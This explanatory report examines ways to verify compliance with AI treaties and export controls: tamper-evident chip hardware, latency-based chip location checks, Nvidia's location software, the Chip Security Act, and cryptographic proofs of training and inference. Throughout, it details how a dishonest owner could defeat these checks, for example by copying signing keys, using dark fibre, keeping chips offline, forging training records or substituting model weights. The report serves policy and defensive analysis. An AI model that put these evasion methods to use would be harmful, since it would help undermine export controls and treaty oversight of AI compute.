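The mechanisms a treaty would most need include on-chip counting, flexHEG, off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari places all four in the third grade, but also rates physical inspection and power monitoring, which are available now, as strong fits for a treaty. The mismatch between what a treaty needs and what is ready therefore mainly concerns devices inside the chip, which are much less developed than inspection, satellite imagery and electricity metering.

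The grades are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be more advanced. Some of that reading is already out of date. Ansari wrote that GPU confidential computing could not cover many GPUs at once, but VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs.

Time may also be short. Ansari takes CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and adds four years for the new chips to spread. If work began in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari's pessimistic guess is that nobody will be able to impose these mechanisms by about 2032, because too many countries will make advanced chips and developers will have much less need for large clusters. The optimistic guess is 2036.

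In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had fabricated flexHEG or the off-switches, or tested either against physical attack. People have built some of the parts, including one flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. PL Network's directory lists a team that has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof hardware and raised philanthropic funding. Jonathan Happel's company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruiting post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes them as preventing even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but that is the company's own account. An outside laboratory's attempt to break one would be much better evidence.

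### Evidence instead of prevention

Ansari argues that governance hardware should not aim to be tamper-proof, and divides opponents into three tiers. Companies avoiding a rule will mostly attack software, and secure boot and signed firmware can largely handle those attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can also glitch chips or read secrets from their power use. States can edit circuits under a microscope, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips. Protection therefore only has to make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two tiers, while tampering by states has to leave evidence, the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies when it monitors nuclear material.

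The claim about states depends on a cost per chip that nobody has published. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, and imagine a state that openly abandons a treaty, assigns thousands of specialists to the problem and makes disabling the devices routine. Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent survey found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture that gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. The paper therefore proposes a system that requires no processor trusted by both sides. The system records hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre, and inspectors watch the building for hidden connections.

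The case for tamper evidence rests largely on sampling. Suppose an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of the chips, and a seal reveals tampering with probability *d*. Inspectors who check *n* chips at random will find at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *f* · *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips and the seals are perfect, checking 60 chips gives a 95% chance of finding the tampering. If the seals reveal only half of the break-ins, checking 120 gives the same chance. Mediocre seals are therefore good enough when cheating requires altering many chips. If the owner alters only ten, inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the chips to have the same chance. Ten chips are too few for a large training run but more than enough to steal a model's weights, so evidence of tampering after the fact is much more useful for verifying treaties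 than for protecting secrets.

Tamper-evident devices are also easier to build, because they probably don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. A false alarm may cause a dispute, but it doesn't ruin the chip.

All of this requires inspectors who can get in, who have a list of where the chips are and permission to arrive without much notice, and who have some way to tell a repair from an attack. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining attestation with verifiable records of who enters and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view. Visits also have to be frequent. Llama 3 took 54 days to train, so an owner who removed the controls the day after a quarterly inspection could finish training a model of that size before the next visit.

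Governments must then act on what inspectors find. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent, although Petrie and Aarne cite it as a treaty that made cheating riskier through surprise inspections. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the United States suspected the cause within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued for another decade. A government accused of breaking the seals on its AI chips could plausibly blame a technician replacing a faulty cable, because a large data centre would nearly always have such repairs under way.

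## Can response time show where a chip is?

Inspectors can only check the seals on chips they can find. Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $13.5 billion.

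Latency-based (or ping-based) location verification is a way to look for such chips remotely. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whatever signed it is near the landmark.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through glass fibre. The nonce has to travel out and the signature has to travel back, so a chip *d* kilometres away cannot answer in less than 2*d*/200 milliseconds. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, then

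*d* ≤ 100 · *t*

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. But the 200 km circle also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and several Indonesian islands, so the response time does not show whether the chip is in Singapore.

The figure of 200 km assumes ordinary fibre. Microwave links and the newer hollow-core fibres carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier who expects a rich opponent should use 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100. Shenzhen could then answer in 17 ms, which is still far too slow to pass for Singapore. Nearer neighbours leave much less room:

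| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply at full light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Tokyo | Shanghai | 1,760 km | 17.6 ms | 11.7 ms |
| Seoul | Weihai | 430 km | 4.3 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |

The response time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Suppose a reply takes 12 ms and the chip usually spends 10 of them signing. A verifier who subtracts nothing gets a circle with a radius of 1,200 km. Subtracting the usual 10 ms shrinks the radius to 200 km, but if the owner can make the chip sign in 8 ms, the signal had 4 ms to travel and the chip could be 400 km away. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce that signature, and each millisecond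 of uncertainty about that time adds 100 km to the radius.

### Why delay works in one direction

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot send it early, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. Congestion, slow routers and indirect cable routes also only add time. Every error, accidental or deliberate, therefore makes the chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away.

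That makes ordinary network noise easy to handle. The verifier needs only the fastest ping, and if one ping in ten avoids congestion, the chance that at least one of 50 does is over 99%.

Winding cables are a bigger problem, because they delay every ping, even when the owner is honest. Suppose the cable route is twice the straight-line distance, and equipment and signing add half a millisecond. The response time of a chip *d* kilometres from the landmark then shows only that the chip is within 2*d* + 50 km of the landmark. To rule out a forbidden place, this distance must be less than the distance from the landmark to that place. A landmark in Singapore can rule out Shenzhen for chips up to about 1,275 km away. One in Taipei can rule out Fuzhou only for chips up to 100 km away, so covering Taiwan alone would take several landmarks.

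With several landmarks, the chip must lie in the area where all the circles overlap. In 2005 the security researchers Srdjan Čapkun and Jean-Pierre Hubaux pointed out that if a device falsely claims to be at a point inside a triangle of landmarks, that point is closer than its true position to at least one landmark. To support the claim, the device would have to answer that landmark faster than light allows.

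### From bank cards to internet hosts

The idea started with fraud at short range. A customer pays for a meal by card in a crooked restaurant, whose terminal secretly relays the card's messages to an accomplice at a jeweller's. The jeweller's terminal receives valid answers from the customer's card, so the customer pays for a diamond. No signature scheme prevents this, because none of the messages are forged.

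Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a remedy in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). Their protocol keeps slow cryptography out of the timed part:

1. The prover picks a list of random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The prover combines it with the next bit on its list, an operation that takes almost no time, and returns the result. The verifier times this exchange.
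3. They repeat step 2 for every bit on the list.
4. The prover opens the commitment and signs a record of the whole exchange. Nobody times this step.

A distant cheater who wants to appear close has to answer before the verifier's bit arrives, and so has to guess it. The chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds is about one in a million. Some contactless payment cards now run a timed check of this kind. It would also help for AI chips to prepare the answer beforehand and sign afterwards, because this would remove most of the signing time from the measurement. However, internet routers still add far more delay than the direct radio link that Brands and Chaum had in mind.

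Other researchers wanted to locate computers on the internet, mostly to choose a nearby server or the right language, and assumed the computers were not trying to deceive anyone. Bamba Gueye and colleagues, in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), drew circles around many landmarks and took the overlap. Their median error was under 25 km in Western Europe and under 100 km in the United States. The landmarks first pinged one another to measure the network's actual speed, and using that slower figure instead of the speed of light in fibre made the circles smaller.

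A dishonest owner could defeat this calibration with dark fibre, a cable that one customer leases and runs for itself, because it avoids congestion and most routers. If ordinary traffic from Shenzhen to Singapore takes 45 ms and a verifier clears every chip that answers within 40 ms, an owner with dark fibre could answer from Shenzhen in about 30 ms. A cutoff based on the physical limit does not have this weakness.

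*Dude, Where's That IP?* (Phillipa Gill and colleagues, 2010) studied hosts that try to fake their location. A host can shift its estimated position by delaying some of its replies, but the shift is imprecise, and a large shift tends to make the region where the host might be implausibly big. Methods that also used information about the route were easier to fool, at least for an opponent who ran a large network.

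*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies this work to AI chips and compares three types of location method. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but it often fails indoors, and equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers is accurate to 50–500 metres in cities, but it relies on insecure public infrastructure and would probably need an antenna on the chip. Timing is the least precise, at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but the hardest to fake.

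According to IAPS, finding a chip anywhere on Earth needs dense landmarks and has several unsolved problems. Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country needs only an upper bound on its distance from a landmark, and IAPS thinks this ability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It estimates that a software-only system for this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 33 chips.

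### Ways around a timed reply

Response time shows where the private key is, which may not be where the chip is. If an owner copies the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen, and the server timing the reply will measure the distance to that computer. TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel's processors for under $1,000, but not from Nvidia's. So it matters which component signs the reply. If the location software uses a key in the host CPU or in a separate security module, a smuggler doesn't need to steal the key and can leave that component in Singapore while shipping the GPUs.

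A better timing protocol would not help if the device's key has been copied. Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that when a device has no secret of its own, accomplices near each landmark can together imitate a device at any claimed position. A device whose key has been copied no longer has a secret of its own, so the same attack works.

Another approach is to identify the chip itself, since no two chips are quite identical and a program can measure some of the differences. *DrawnApart* (Laor et al., 2022) used a web page to give a computer's graphics chip small drawing tasks and time its individual processing units. The method could often tell apart chips of the same model, and was tested on about 2,500 devices. These were consumer machines whose owners were not trying to fool the test, so the result is only suggestive for data-centre GPUs held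 by an adversary.

Even a perfect fingerprint cannot be timed tightly enough to show where a chip is. If the measurement takes a second, the owner can pass the task to the GPU in Shenzhen and return its answer through the computer in Singapore, which adds about 30 ms to a job that already takes 1,000 ms. A second of uncertainty corresponds to 100,000 km, more than twice the Earth's circumference. A fingerprint can show that a given chip still exists and works somewhere, which would help an inspector match the chip to its record.

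A simpler option for smugglers is to keep the chip off the internet. A chip's failure to respond is only weak evidence of smuggling, since honest owners also have chips in storage, under repair or in buildings with no outside connection. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips, smugglers have taken 20,000 of them and keep them all offline, and 5% of the other 980,000 do not respond. The verifier then finds 69,000 unresponsive chips, 71% of which were not smuggled.

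Smuggled chips tend to disappear in batches, so investigators would do better to look at groups of chips than at single chips. If one reseller's customers account for 2,000 chips and none has ever responded, that is a strong lead. IAPS expects regulators to compare chips that went to the same buyer or through the same shipping company. This requires a registry of who bought which chip, so that regulators know which chips should be responding.

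A reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, and its owner could ship it elsewhere the same day. Regular pings deal with this reasonably well, because moving a rack abroad and setting it up again takes days, and a chip that stopped replying for a week and never resumed would stand out. IAPS notes that a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time may mean someone has moved it, although a new cable route can have the same effect.

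More precise timing cannot detect remote use. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in a Malaysian data centre gets their computing power while the chips stay where they should be, so their response times look normal. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this workaround, and enforcing it takes customer records. Overseas data centres that supply firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the department's measure of chip power, now need a US licence, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). An H100 scores about 4,700 points, so the limit is roughly 2,500 H100s.

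### Ten million simulated scenarios

The most detailed comparison with other methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It assesses whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation (GPS, network-based methods and pings) are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. That fits the threat model in which the owner is the suspect, because the owner would hold the camera or fill in the inventory.

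CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much pings and physical inspection would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection.

The result is less surprising than the number of scenarios suggests, because nearly all of the cost of pinging is fixed, while the cost of inspection grows with every visit. If IAPS's $1 million covered a million chips, pinging would cost $1 per chip for several years of coverage. An inspection that cost $10,000 and covered a site with 1,000 chips would cost $10 per chip, and it would have to be repeated. Such numbers can therefore vary widely in a simulation without making inspection cheaper than pinging.

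Detections per dollar is also a narrow measure, because the two methods do different parts of the same job. A batch of chips that doesn't respond becomes a smuggling case only when somebody visits the address. CSET accepts this and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads.

CSET also says that pings have serious limitations. Their accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond, so even the best case requires a landmark in the same metropolitan area and a chip that answers almost instantly. Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter. The volume of smuggling is also uncertain, because researchers have to estimate it from the schemes that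 investigators have uncovered.

CSET's aims are modest enough to be achievable despite these limits. It wants location checks to give leads to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, and to make smugglers spend money on evasion. It recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria.

### What Nvidia now requires

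On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites after delivery.

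Fleet Intelligence is free and began as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs, according to Dylan Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Customers use it to see their GPUs on one screen, watch for faults and check cryptographically that nobody has altered them. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

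How well this works against a dishonest customer depends on details that Nvidia has not announced. The customer installs the software on machines it controls, and data from the server is only as reliable as the server's software. A signed and timed reply from the GPU itself would be much harder to fake. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date.

The requirement also covers only part of the trade. A smuggler's front company may not be a neocloud, and chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on. The software covers 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and those GPUs belong to customers who had reasons to want the software.

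Nvidia does, however, have considerable leverage over honest and careless customers, because neoclouds depend on it for their next shipment. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia can therefore insist on regular location checks without breaking into anyone's server. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that if the tool helps get them approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

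Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tighter rules.

### The Chip Security Act

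Congress may soon require such checks. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill's supporters stress in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that it does not require a kill switch. Newsroom America lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, company attestations, and a ping-based signal that a GPU would have to send when it comes online.

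These options offer very different protection. A company's attestation is a statement by its staff, not one signed by a chip. It needs no new technology and gives officials somebody to prosecute if it is false, but a smuggler would readily sign one. Of the options, it is the most similar to the inventory tools that CSET found insecure. If the Commerce Department accepted it as sufficient, the law would mostly burden companies that were already honest. Only inspections and pings meet CSET's criteria, and sites with no internet connection need inspections because they cannot answer a ping.

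As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, but the March 2026 text allows a year. If the president signed the later version this month, the rule could take effect as late as December 2027. It would apply only to new exports, so it would not cover chips that had already been smuggled.

The industry's doubts about feasibility look weaker than they did in March, when the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates untested and potentially infeasible. On 12 November, MIT Technology Review published Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia's staff privately disagreed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster says the staff never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the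 technology was readily available.

Foster's recollection now matters less, because Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to argue that checking locations is infeasible. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns those chips, keeps them in buildings it runs, and tracks them to prevent theft, so it has no reason to fake the replies. Most current users of Fleet Intelligence don't either. The association's word "untested" therefore still applies to the harder case, in which the owner is the smuggler and can physically tamper with the server.

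A test of that case would be cheap compared with the trade it is meant to police. The Commerce Department could give a team of outside specialists a few GPUs in one country and ask them to make the landmarks' measurements indicate that the chips were in another. The test would measure the cost of cheating per chip.

The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's text, and Congress was still considering them on 3 December.

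An analyst at the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending measures succeed as high as 65%. Those measures include location checks, limits on chipmaking equipment and more congressional oversight of exports, so the odds for location checks alone may be lower.

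Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. A chip's location would then determine whether it could work. A smuggler could no longer defeat the check by keeping the chip offline, and would have to break the chip's own security.

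## What can cryptography prove about AI computation?

A chip's location does not show what its owner is doing with it, so a government that limits training also needs to check claims such as "we trained this model on that data with 10<sup>25</sup> operations". A treaty partner may also want to check that answers came from an approved model. A prover can support such claims without publishing the model. It can keep committed records for others to replay, supply a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, or open a small random part of the computation to inspection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) has lower overhead than these methods, but the machine's owner can defeat it with equipment costing less than $1,000.

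### Replaying part of a training run

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer measures the model's error on a batch of data, works out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Once the developer has fixed the starting weights, the data, its order and the settings, these should determine the result of each step, so a verifier can rerun a short piece of the training and compare the results.

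Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a scheme for governments on this fact. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it led to those snapshots, and governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The replay itself could work like this:

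1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the ordered dataset and the training program.
2. During training, it commits to the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments.
3. Once the verifier holds these commitments, it picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the data and the weights at the start. The parties check both against the commitments, rerun the segment on hardware they both trust, and compare the result with the committed weights at the end.
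5. The verifier adds up the operations in all the segments to get the total for the run.

One hash can commit the developer to a billion records. To build this structure, called a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. To open a single record, the developer reveals it along with 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, and keeps the other records private.

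Random replays catch false segments the way random inspections catch broken seals. If 1% of segments are false and the verifier replays 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the developer about 95% of the time. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 30,000 segments, 300 are 1% of the work, so checking a $100 million run costs about $1 million. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 replays catch the developer about 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

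A developer that had already trained a model in secret would need only one false segment, in which the weights jump from random numbers to the finished model. Replaying 300 of 30,000 segments at random would catch it only 1% of the time, so the verifier should also replay the segments in which the weights moved furthest. If the developer spread the jump over thousands of segments to avoid this check, random sampling would catch it.

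Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses similar records to show that somebody did the work of training a model. Someone who stole the finished weights would not have these records, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging them would take at least as much work as honest training. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that forged records could pass the check with significantly less work. The attack starts from the finished model, picks an arbitrary earlier one, and calculates small changes to the training data that make the earlier model appear to lead to the later one.

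Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found more weaknesses in proof-of-learning and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning optimises its weights.

The forgers in these papers started with a finished model and constructed a false training history for it. Shavit's scheme makes this much harder because the chips take their own snapshots and a verifier can require commitments during the run. A forger would need to finish the model before the declared run began, which requires chips that the verifier doesn't know about. However, nobody has proved the scheme secure, and Shavit lists a new variant of proof-of-learning among the problems still to solve.

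The parties also need somewhere to do the replay, since the developer won't send its weights to a rival. A computing facility that both sides trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, instead replay the samples inside a TEE on the provider's own machines. The provider records only the values at the edges of small blocks, such as four layers of the model over three training steps, so the TEE never has to hold the whole model.

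*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, reports that this slowed training by 11–36%. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE itself. Their method would protect a customer from a cloud company that cuts corners, but not an arms inspector from a state that owns the server.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it did a computation correctly while revealing nothing else about it. Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take far less effort than doing it. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices (tables of numbers) takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C* = *AB*, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 50 million. A wrong *C* passes only if the two results happen to match, which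 has a negligible chance of occurring when the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.

Modern systems apply this idea to a whole model. The prover writes the computation as equations, commits to the weights and every intermediate value, and answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose a false value. It mixes random numbers into its answers so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

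The extra work falls on the prover, which must account for every intermediate value using whole numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips are fastest on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proving one fine-tuning step (a small further round of training) on a model with 7 billion weights allocates 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model. The times below come mostly from Xia and colleagues' survey. Because the hardware and security settings differ, the times indicate orders of magnitude but can't be used for ranking.

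| What the prover shows | Weights in the model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a 2,048-token query | 13 billion | 13 minutes | One Nvidia A100 |
| The same task, as Xia and colleagues measured it | 7 billion | About 25 minutes, projected from one layer | One slower A100 |
| Every token of a generated text | 270 million | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token | Server CPU |
| A 16,000-token sequence, by the start-up Attestable | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token | One Nvidia H100 |
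| One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 4 to 5½ minutes | One A100 |

Verifying a proof is much faster than generating it and usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. In Xia and colleagues' own tests, proving one layer of a query took 249 to 341 times as long as computing it, and proving a fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long.

Attestable's figure is the outlier. Its August 2026 launch post said of practical zero-knowledge proofs: "was considered impossible. We solved it." noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company's technical post is more careful. According to that post, the system is limited to 16,000 tokens and rounds the main multiplications to 8-bit integers, and the results are alpha. The post doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders cannot check how hard it would be to make a false proof.

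Even so, Attestable proves tokens about 20 times faster than the 13-billion-weight system in the table, on a model more than twice the size. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote that full proofs for machine-learning models "still appear to be infeasible". That was too pessimistic about single answers, since a 1,000-token answer would now take about 19 seconds to prove, but it is still roughly right about a whole service. A data centre that generates a million tokens a second would need about 19,000 H100s to prove them all, but only about 190 to prove a random 1%.

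A proof shows only that the output came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can exploit this by keeping a model's declared size but choosing weights that reduce the real work to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes, so the verifier also has to know that the committed weights belong to the tested model.

Implementation errors can also make a proof unreliable. The public code for one leading prover accepts a proof even after someone changes the weights, because it does not tie the weights' values to the claim.

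### Proving a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Nobody will prove every operation in a large run, but a verifier may not need that.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a model's test score instead of how the model was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test inputs, and the developer proves that the model reaches its claimed score on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on a 512-token input took 131 seconds. The proof does not show how much computing power the developer used, which is what most proposed limits restrict.

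*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) combines replay with zero-knowledge proofs, which removes the need for a shared facility. The developer commits to its training plan, data and starting weights, and hashes intermediate results at every step. Recording devices on the cables between servers also hash the traffic, which gives the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the developer. When the auditor picks a step, the developer reruns it on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct and match the earlier hashes. The auditor checks 4,605 numbers, so if 1% were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10<sup>−20</sup>, by the same formula as before. Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running total and fails if the total passes a declared limit.

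Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their approach would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from making the chips give repeatable results. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom silicon. Guarantee processors would need custom silicon unless engineers can fit them to existing hardware.

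The paper's title overstates its results. Its cost figures are estimates for an unbuilt system. The riskiest milestone is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the half of a training step that works out how to change the weights, for a model with at least a million weights. The paper reports that nobody has demonstrated such a proof, and that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, although leading developers use all three. Xia and colleagues cite the same paper under a more modest title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

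### Opening a random path

Anchuri and colleagues give up some certainty for speed. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each value *a<sub>j</sub>* is a simple function *φ* of a weighted sum of values in the layer before:

*a<sub>j</sub>* = *φ*(Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*)

The server commits to all these values. The client picks one output at random, asks for the values that fed into it, and checks the sum using the weights of the model it expected. It then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches its own query. A substituted model tends to differ only in the late layers, so if the client instead checked single values scattered through the network, as Anchuri and colleagues had considered, the checks in the early layers would usually pass.

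This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the test caught every model that behaved very differently from the expected one, and several natural attempts to forge the values failed. The method suits a provider that answers many queries and would lose its customers if one of them caught it cheating. If a single check caught a substitution only 10% of the time, 30 checks would catch it 96% of the time.

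The guarantee is less useful for governance because it covers only models that behave substantially differently from the approved one. A developer evading a rule might serve the approved model with one small, dangerous change. The opened values also reveal something about the model, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret would need a zero-knowledge version, which would be slower.

### What the proofs leave out

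All these methods show that declared inputs led to declared outputs. A verifier needs other evidence for the rest.

| What no proof supplies | How a prover could take advantage | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of undeclared compute | Train on chips the verifier has never heard of | Chip production and sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| Honest inputs | Commit to one dataset and describe another | Network taps, data purchase records, interviews with staff |
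| A judgement that a run is dangerous | Build a dangerous model below the limit | Tests of the model by outside experts |
| Safe keeping of keys | Sign false records with a copied key | Guards, seals, logs of who used the key |
| Identical results from different chips | Blame a false result on rounding | Logs of hardware and software, which inspectors can compare with the machines |

Establishing that inputs are honest is hard. A developer could prove that a public filter flagged less than 1% of its training data, but the proof would not show whether the filter recognises what a rule forbids. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk, but a proof that a run used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> shows only that it was below the threshold, not that the model is safe. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its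 early stages, so better cryptography would not help much in assessing safety.

### When honest chips disagree

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software, so even an honest replay often gives slightly different numbers. Verifiers have usually allowed a margin for these differences, which lets a cheater make changes small enough to fall within it.

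The margin may be unnecessary when the verifier is checking a model's answers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip model, software versions, number format and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together) were the same. The only true randomness came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them, and modern software rarely uses these.

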